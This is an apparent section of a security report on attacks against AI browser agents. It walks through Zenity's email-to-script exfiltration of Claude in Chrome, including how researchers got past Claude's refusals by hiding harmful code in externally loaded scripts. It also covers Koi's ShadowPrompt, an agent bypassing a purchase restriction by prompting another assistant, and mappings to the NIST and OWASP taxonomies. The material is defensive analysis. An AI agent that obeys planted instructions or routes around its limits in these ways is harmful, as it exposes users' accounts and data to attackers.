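In *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, the developer sshh12 (2026) counted 21 tools in the extension's code. Most do things a person would do, such as click, type or switch tabs. One runs JavaScript in the current page, with access to the page's contents and variables. This is useful to developers because a model that can inspect a broken page can often repair it.

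The security company Zenity warned about this tool in an earlier threat analysis, also titled *Claude in Chrome*. The extension uses whatever accounts the user is logged in to, and users can't turn that off. This tool runs model-written code inside the user's sessions, without the separation that a preview frame provides.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how the company's researchers then attacked the extension. In outline, the attack worked like this:

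1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains planted instructions.
2. The user asks Claude to summarize their latest emails.
3. Claude reads the email and uses its tool to run a short script in the browser.
4. The script loads more code from a server the attacker controls.
5. That code requests the user's messages from Gmail, using the existing login, and sends them to the attacker.
6. Claude gives the user the summary they asked for.

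Claude refused to run code that openly read the page or contacted a server. The researchers got around this by putting the harmful parts in outside code. Claude loaded that code without reading it, so its refusals were based on only a small part of the program.

Zenity also extended the attack beyond the inbox. In one test, the code gave the attacker's account permission to edit every file in the user's Google Drive, and that access would survive a password change. In others, the code read emailed login codes and links, which the researchers used to enter the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. Zenity reports that the code ran whether or not the user had chosen the mode in which Claude asks before acting, though in the Drive test the user did approve a plan. The post gives no success rate.

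Zenity calls this "universal XSS". Claude's tool works on any site the extension is allowed to visit, whereas the script in the bank's assistant could act only on the bank's site. An instruction in Gmail can therefore lead to a script running in Google Drive, even if Google encodes every email correctly and neither site has any other flaw.

### Why the page's policy didn't stop the script

Gmail has a strict policy for scripts, but it covers only some ways of running code in the page. According to its documentation, the browser automation tool Gasoline first tries to turn text into code inside the page, but Gmail's policy blocks this attempt. Gasoline then uses Chrome's scripting interface for extensions, which Chrome exempts from the page's policy. Gasoline's developers are advertising their own product, but their account fits W3C's instruction that a page's policy shouldn't interfere with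 extensions.

Extensions can also use Chrome's debugging interface. Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol* explains that an extension can offer the abilities of Chrome's developer tools, including evaluating expressions and editing a page's JavaScript while it runs. For example, a line of script typed into the developer console runs without a nonce, even on a page with a strict policy, because the browser treats it as a command from the person in control of the browser.

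The protocol's command for evaluating code has a setting, on by default, that permits `eval` even where the page's policy forbids it. Gasoline's documentation says tools that rely on this command have trouble on sites such as Gmail, which is hard to reconcile with that default. Google's sample code for extensions shows how to attach the debugger to frames inside a page, so putting a frame on a separate origin doesn't keep out an extension with the debugger permission.

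Claude in Chrome's script tool most likely used the debugging interface. CHEQ, a company that detects automated visitors, found in *The Cyborg Session* that the extension can use this interface to run JavaScript in any open page. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* says that the "scripting" permission lets Claude read text on pages, while the "debugger" permission lets it control the browser. sshh12 also found that the extension used scripting to read pages and the debugger to click, but didn't record which interface the script tool used.

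The limits of Chrome's scripting interface also suggest that the extension uses the debugger, which accepts a string of code directly. The scripting interface accepts functions and files that come with the extension, but not a string of new code. To use it for code the model had just written, the extension would have to pass the code to `eval` or a similar function, which Gmail's policy would normally block in the page.

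The exemption allows the code to start but doesn't cover everything it does afterwards. A script typed into the developer console can run on a page with a strict policy and still fail to contact an outside server, because the request comes from the page and `connect-src` applies to it. The table shows how policies A and B would treat Zenity's attack if Gmail used them and the script ran in the Gmail page through the debugger.

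| Step in the attack | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's tool starts a script | Allows it | Allows it |
| The script imports code from an outside server | Allows it | Allows it |
| The code requests the user's messages from Gmail | Allows it | Allows it |
| The code sends the messages to an outside server in a background request | Allows it | Stops it |

Both policies allow the import because `'strict-dynamic'` lets a running script load another. Without that keyword, a page's policy could block code from unknown servers, and Zenity would have had to get the harmful code past Claude.

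Policy B would have interrupted the inbox theft only in the form Zenity used. The code could instead have opened an outside URL containing the messages, or forwarded them from the user's Gmail account, which needs no connection to an outside server. The Drive attack likewise shared the files through Google's servers.

Removing the script tool from Claude would have made the attacks on Gmail and Drive much harder, but an agent can still do harm with ordinary clicks and typing. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity also got OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, to fill an Amazon basket and change the delivery address. Atlas wasn't allowed to click the final purchase button, so it prompted Amazon's own assistant to place the order.

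### Anthropic's response and the current product

Zenity sent Anthropic its first report on December 27, 2025, through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws. That report covered getting from an email to a script, and Anthropic closed it as "Informative" a month later. Zenity had meanwhile sent a second report, on January 12, 2026, that included the account takeovers. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate, and Anthropic later said it was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs writes that the risks "persist to this day".

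The second report deserved a separate answer. Even if it had the same cause as the first, a script that takes over a Slack account is more urgent than one that displays a message. GitHub, for example, treats that difference as decisive in its bounty rules.

Anthropic has since released the extension to every paid plan, as it announced in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. The company now trains its models on a growing library of attacks and uses classifiers called probes to scan what Claude reads. Another classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match.

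No attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, even without the probes and classifiers, so the company replaced that test with a harder one. The table shows results from the new test, as percentages of the attacks that reached the model.

| Model | No added safeguards | Probes available in November 2025 | Current probes and action classifier |
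|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | Not reported | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | Not reported | 0.3% |

The older probes made almost no difference to these attacks. Much of the improvement came from newer models, and the current safeguards stopped the attacks that still worked on Opus 5. Anthropic says the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5 were all low severity.

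These are good results, but Anthropic doesn't mention Zenity's attack or give separate figures for the script tool. Zenity's method would be a difficult test for the action classifier, because the script Claude runs can look harmless while the code it imports does the damage. Blocking the script tool from loading any outside code would stop that method even if the classifier didn't recognize the attack, although some developers would miss the feature.

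Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, in which users approve each action themselves, let Claude proceed after an automatic check, or skip both approvals and automatic checks. The automatic check is the default in the newer version of the side panel. The guide also lists "Completing instructions from emails or web content" among the things Claude may never do. Unlike a ban on certain websites, this rule works only if the model or a classifier recognizes where an instruction came from.

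Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises against using the extension for work accounts with sensitive company data. This sensible advice conflicts with the announcement, which promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals. The safety page also recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. This is the closest a user can get to a preview's separate origin, because the agent's scripts can't use a login that isn't in the profile, whatever instructions the agent follows.

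### ShadowPrompt, from a script to a prompt

Koi's *ShadowPrompt*, published in March 2026, describes an attack on the same extension that Zenity attacked. In Koi's attack, a script led to a prompt rather than the other way around, and the user only had to visit the attacker's website.

The Claude in Chrome extension accepted certain messages from web pages on any subdomain of Anthropic's `claude.ai`. One kind of message, meant for introducing new users to the product, contained a prompt that the extension passed to Claude as if the user had typed it. One of the subdomains hosted CAPTCHA tests, which check that a visitor is human, with code from another company, Arkose Labs.

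Koi found an old version of a CAPTCHA component still on that subdomain. The component accepted messages from any website and displayed text from them as unsanitised HTML. The attack combined the two weaknesses:

1. The attacker's website loads the old component in an invisible frame.
2. The website sends the frame a message containing markup with a script.
3. The component displays the markup, and the script runs with the subdomain's origin.
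4. The script sends a prompt to the extension.
5. The extension recognizes a trusted subdomain and gives Claude the prompt.

From there, the attacker could ask Claude to read the user's email or send messages in their name. As in SearchLeak, marking web content as untrusted wouldn't have helped.

A content security policy could have stopped this attack because the vulnerable code was on an ordinary web page. A strict policy on the CAPTCHA page would have blocked the injected event handler. The `frame-ancestors` directive, which lists the sites that may embed a page, could have kept the attacker's website from loading the component.

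Anthropic made a mistake similar to the wildcard entries in Microsoft's image lists by having the extension trust every subdomain. That meant also trusting another company's code, including any old versions still online. A preview domain would be dangerous for the same reason if an extension accepted commands from it, even if the domain held little or no data.

Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, one day before Zenity's first report. Anthropic confirmed it within a day and released a fix on January 15 that accepted messages only from `https://claude.ai` itself. Arkose Labs fixed its component on February 19. The user's accounts were at similar risk in both cases, but the difference in treatment is understandable. Koi had found a faulty check that could be corrected, while Zenity's attack used the script tool as Anthropic had designed it.

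The stricter check still relied on the page's address. In May 2026 the security company LayerX showed that even a browser extension with no special permissions could run a script inside `claude.ai` and use it to give Claude commands. CyberScoop reports that Claude's extension didn't verify who was running the script. Claude's extension could have placed the script's prompt in the side panel and waited for the user to send it, so that a script on a web page couldn't start a task by itself.

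## Where these attacks fall in NIST's taxonomy

Companies often disagreed with the researchers about what kind of problem these reports described. Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as "Informative", OpenAI's reviewers marked Permiso's "Not Applicable", and the bank thought its flaw could affect only the customer who found it. Web security engineers and machine-learning researchers also use different words for the same events. NIST wrote its taxonomy partly to give both groups a common vocabulary.

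The current edition, AI 100-2e2025, dates from March 2025. Its lead author, Apostol Vassilev, later published the proof about guardrails.

### How NIST sorts attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

NIST's first two distinctions do little to separate the attacks on chat products. The first is between predictive systems, such as a spam filter, and generative ones, which produce text, images or other media. The second is between attacks during training and attacks on a system already in use. DeepSeek's chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude in Chrome are all generative systems, and the researchers attacked each of them when it was already in use.

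For generative systems, NIST lists four goals:

- **Availability:** stopping other people from using the system.
- **Integrity:** making the system produce output that serves the attacker instead of its intended purpose.
- **Privacy:** getting restricted information. This includes a company's secrets, because the field says "privacy" where security engineers would usually say "confidentiality".
- **Misuse:** getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output.

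An attacker's access can mean control over the training data, control over the model, the ability to send it queries, or control over resources that it reads while in use. NIST calls the last of these "resource control", and indirect prompt injection depends on it. Anyone who can email a Copilot user or send a customer an invoice has it. This may be the most useful part of the taxonomy for a company, which can list every place in its product where a stranger can leave text for the model. For a bank, a thorough list would include the payment reference.

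Some attacks don't fit NIST's division between direct and indirect injection. In SearchLeak, a third party put the attack text in a link, and Copilot received it as the user's own query, so the attacker didn't have to change any resource. Quarkslab's testers wrote to the medical assistant themselves, which makes their attack direct, but the script could run in another user's session.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the model, to "black-box", where they know little or nothing. The researchers who found EchoLeak were near the black-box end because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used. But they did know which hosts Copilot's page allowed and how a Teams server handled image addresses, and the attack depended on this. NIST's levels cover knowledge of a model's training data, design and parameters, but not this kind of information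 about the web application.

### What the 2025 edition covers

NIST added an index of attacks and their identifiers to the 2025 edition so that people could refer to individual attacks. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and the index lists it under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use it against all three. Direct prompting attacks are NISTAML.018. The identifiers NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017 appear in the text but not in the index.

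Section 3.4 of the document covers indirect prompt injection. Its part on integrity has the identifier .027, listed in the index as "Misaligned Outputs". The examples include false summaries, answers that hide a source, and answers that send people to fake login pages. Vassilev and colleagues also describe ways to conceal an injection, such as placing it where a reader won't see it or encoding it in Base64 for the model to decode. Researchers later placed injections out of readers' sight in attacks on the bank and GitHub, and Johann Rehberger had already used Base64 against DeepSeek.

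The same section describes two kinds of privacy attack. "Compromising connected resources" (.039) means making the system leak private information from a resource it can access, for example by forwarding emails to the attacker. "Leaking information from user interactions" (.036) covers an experiment in which planted instructions made a model persuade users to reveal their names, which it then passed on through a web address. Under .036, Vassilev and colleagues also mention Markdown image rendering as another way to extract data.

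NIST's taxonomy covers agents in only two paragraphs, in section 3.5, which has no identifier of its own. Because agents can use tools, an attacker who hijacks one may be able to run arbitrary code or exfiltrate data from the agent's environment. The section describes security research on agents as still at an early stage, which was fair in March 2025.

### The draft on agents

On January 8, 2026, NIST asked the public for information about securing AI agents. According to its Federal Register notice (2026), organizations were already adapting established practices, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and trying new ones, such as training models to rank instructions by their source.

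NIST published a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, SP 2400-102e2026, on November 9. All five authors also worked on the 2025 edition. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and ways to mitigate them. The draft has a general index of attacks and a new one for attacks on agents, but the announcement doesn't list the categories or identifiers in either. NIST is accepting comments until December 18, 2026, and the 2025 edition remains the finished version until NIST completes the new one.

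"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's name for AI in general. The draft's abstract repeats the 2025 edition's almost word for word, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". So the draft covers the same kinds of system as before, including ordinary office assistants, not just machines more intelligent than people.

### Four cases under the 2025 identifiers

The table applies the 2025 definitions to one case of each kind.

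| Case | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | Misaligned outputs (NISTAML.027) | Leaking information from user interactions (NISTAML.036) | Compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script: the text file in DeepSeek's chat | Yes | Yes, because the reply was the attacker's markup | No | No, because the script read the session token and the model never had it |
| Image: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes | Yes, because the answer hid its source | Yes, for text from the conversation | Yes, for text from emails and files |
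| False notice: Permiso's page summaries in ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, because the summary contained the attacker's notice and link | No | No |
| Browser agent: Zenity's email to Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes, because the agent carried out the attacker's task | No | Yes, because the attack took messages from the user's mailbox |

The first two identifiers apply to every row, so they don't distinguish an attack that displays a false notice from one that steals an inbox. Integrity in NIST's sense is a broad goal, because almost any planted instruction that a model follows makes it produce something that serves the attacker.

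EchoLeak has all four identifiers. The attacker's email contained a request for the most sensitive text in Copilot's context, and the identifier depends on whether that text came from the user's conversation or from a file. The repair is the same either way because the same image carries out both kinds of text. But the distinction could matter to someone using the index as a checklist. The developer of an email assistant would probably turn to .039, where the examples are forwarded emails and requests to an attacker's address, and could miss the remark about Markdown images under .036.

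The DeepSeek row leaves out the most serious part of the attack, the theft of a session token that could have let the attacker take over the user's session. Neither privacy identifier fits that theft well, and classifying the case under .027 makes it look as if the model only wrote something odd.

Section 3.5 describes Zenity's attack better than any identifier does, because the attacker used a hijacked agent both to run code and to take data. CAISI's agent-hijacking tests, described earlier, also belong in that section. The draft's new index may give such attacks an identifier.

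### No category for output that a browser runs

The 2025 edition has no category for output that a browser interprets as code. NIST's announcement of the draft doesn't mention one either.

The closest match is "output handling", which Vassilev and colleagues list among common practices that make deployed models vulnerable. An application may place a model's output in an element of a web page, or turn it into a command that runs without human supervision. If an attacker can influence that output in a way the developer didn't plan for, the application may suffer an availability, integrity or privacy violation. This describes what happened at DeepSeek and the bank, but the entry is only one sentence long, has no identifier, and doesn't mention scripts or encoding.

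NIST also describes an attack that depends on how other software reads the model's output. The attacker gets the model to replace letters with lookalike characters, so that a later request to another program fails. NIST counts this as an availability attack because it stops something from working. The bank's page, by contrast, kept working and ran what the model had written.

The gap follows from the taxonomy's scope. NIST uses the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. It leaves attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks, including attacks on the platform a model runs on, to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. NIST also says its terminology isn't exhaustive, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes.

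NIST's taxonomy divides a large subject reasonably, and web security already has names for the part it leaves out. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* classifies its demonstration as "LLM-mediated reflected XSS". In reflected XSS, the site returns the injected code in its immediate response. In stored XSS, the site saves the code and sends it to people later, as the medical assistant did with Quarkslab's conversation. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* connects the same fault to CWE-116, the entry for improper encoding or escaping of output in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses.

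A script attack through a chatbot falls on both sides of NIST's boundary. A machine-learning team could record the DeepSeek case as a prompt injection and start work on the model, while the web team sees a report about AI and assumes the problem belongs to someone else. At the bank, the repair that worked was on the web team's side.

### OWASP names the fault directly

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models includes the missing category as LLM05, "Improper Output Handling". OWASP defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it goes to other components. The first consequence OWASP names is XSS in a web browser. It compares the flaw to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because whoever controls the prompt can influence what the next component receives.

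OWASP distinguishes this from overreliance, which means trusting the output too much. The distinction helps with Permiso's false notice, where the danger was that the user would believe it.

The next table applies OWASP's 2025 entries to the same cases. Prompt injection, the first entry on the list, applies to all of them.

| Case | Other OWASP entries that fit | What a developer would look at first |
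|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat | Improper output handling | How the page displays a reply |
| EchoLeak | Sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling | What Copilot may retrieve, and which images reach the page |
| False notice in ChatGPT | Misinformation, loosely | How users can tell whose words they are reading |
| Claude in Chrome | Excessive agency, meaning more abilities or freedom than the task needs | Whether summarizing email requires a script tool |

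Most of OWASP's entries describe a fault in the application, so they read more like a list of repairs. An engineer who sees "improper output handling" knows which code to check. The list is less useful for working out what an attacker might try. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls it clear and practical but notes that it isn't meant to categorize attackers' methods in detail. NIST's scheme is better for this because it starts from the attacker's goals and types of access. A team designing an assistant could use NIST's scheme to think of attacks, then use OWASP's list to check the code.

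OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications on September 2, along with a standard for controlling agents. Prompt injection is still first. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, improper output handling has fallen from fifth to tenth, and excessive agency has risen from sixth to third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* says the update reflects the growing use of agents and retrieval.

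A company that displays its model's replies as HTML shouldn't take comfort from the lower rank, because a ranking only compares risks with each other. The bank learned of its flaw in July 2026, seven weeks before the new list came out. Developers know how to fix this fault, which may be a reason to rank it below prompt injection, but it is just as serious in a product where nobody has fixed it.

A third way to sort attacks is by how they work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents published in November, places each attack in only one of eight classes, based on its decisive mechanism. It separately records the attacker's objective, the tools they abuse and the resulting harm. This makes incidents easier to count because none appears twice, whereas NIST lists indirect prompt injection under three goals.

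The drawback is that somebody has to decide which mechanism was decisive, and two careful people might well choose differently. Zenity's attack could go under "prompt injection and action hijacking", because it began with an email, or under "computer-use and coding-agent attacks", because the damage required Claude's script tool. None of the eight classes is named after output handling, but the survey is about agents, whose output goes to tools more often than to a web page.

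### Designing for an injection that succeeds

For direct attacks, NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model "can and will produce malicious output" if malicious people have access to it. For indirect injection, it similarly says that designers may assume an attack is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, since no current defence stops every technique. This is a suggestion, and the whole document is voluntary guidance.

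Vassilev and colleagues give two examples. A product can use several models with different permissions, or it can let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a well-defined interface. An office assistant that combined the two might handle a supplier's email like this:

1. One model reads the email. It has no tools and can't open the company's files.
2. It fills in a fixed form with the invoice number, the amount and the due date.
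3. Ordinary code checks that each entry has the right format and rejects anything else.
4. A second model, which can search the company's files, receives the completed form but never sees the email.

An email like the one in EchoLeak could still take control of the first model, but that model would have nothing private to put in an image URL. The attacker could falsify the amount or the date, so the company would still need to check both before paying.

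The form works because its entries are so restricted. If it had a comment box, the first model could copy the attacker's instructions into it and the second model would read them. But people often want an assistant to answer questions that don't fit a form, such as whether a supplier's complaint is justified under the contract. To answer that, a model has to read both the complaint and the contract. The company can then restrict what leaves the product, for example by removing images and outside links from the answer.

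Separating the models would not have helped DeepSeek. A model with no tools and no private data can still write a frame containing code, and the page would still have run it. The relevant advice is in NIST's section on supply-chain attacks, where Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to reduce the risk from attacker-controlled output. Encoding replies, sanitising them and enforcing a strict content security policy all follow from that principle. NIST's list of mitigations for indirect prompt injection names none of these measures and instead covers training, detection and ways of processing the input. A developer who read only that list would work on the model and its input and might overlook how the page handles the model's output.

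False notices are harder to prevent by design. A page summary has to be free text, so restricting it to a fixed format would defeat its purpose, and the model needs no special permissions to write a false notice. NIST also recommends educating users about indirect prompt injection, which could help some of them, but a false notice inside ChatGPT's own answer would be difficult to spot even for someone who had been warned.

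Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes the replies to NIST's request for information about AI agents. The AI company Perplexity, the industry group Frontier Model Forum and the security companies Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Other respondents cited adaptive attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time, and rejected counting a model's refusal as a security control.

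A browser that enforces a content security policy is a layer of this kind for web pages, and the list of permitted domains in the eBay researchers' tests was one for an agent. Both depend on someone writing the right rule, which can be hard, as Microsoft's experience with Teams and Bing shows.
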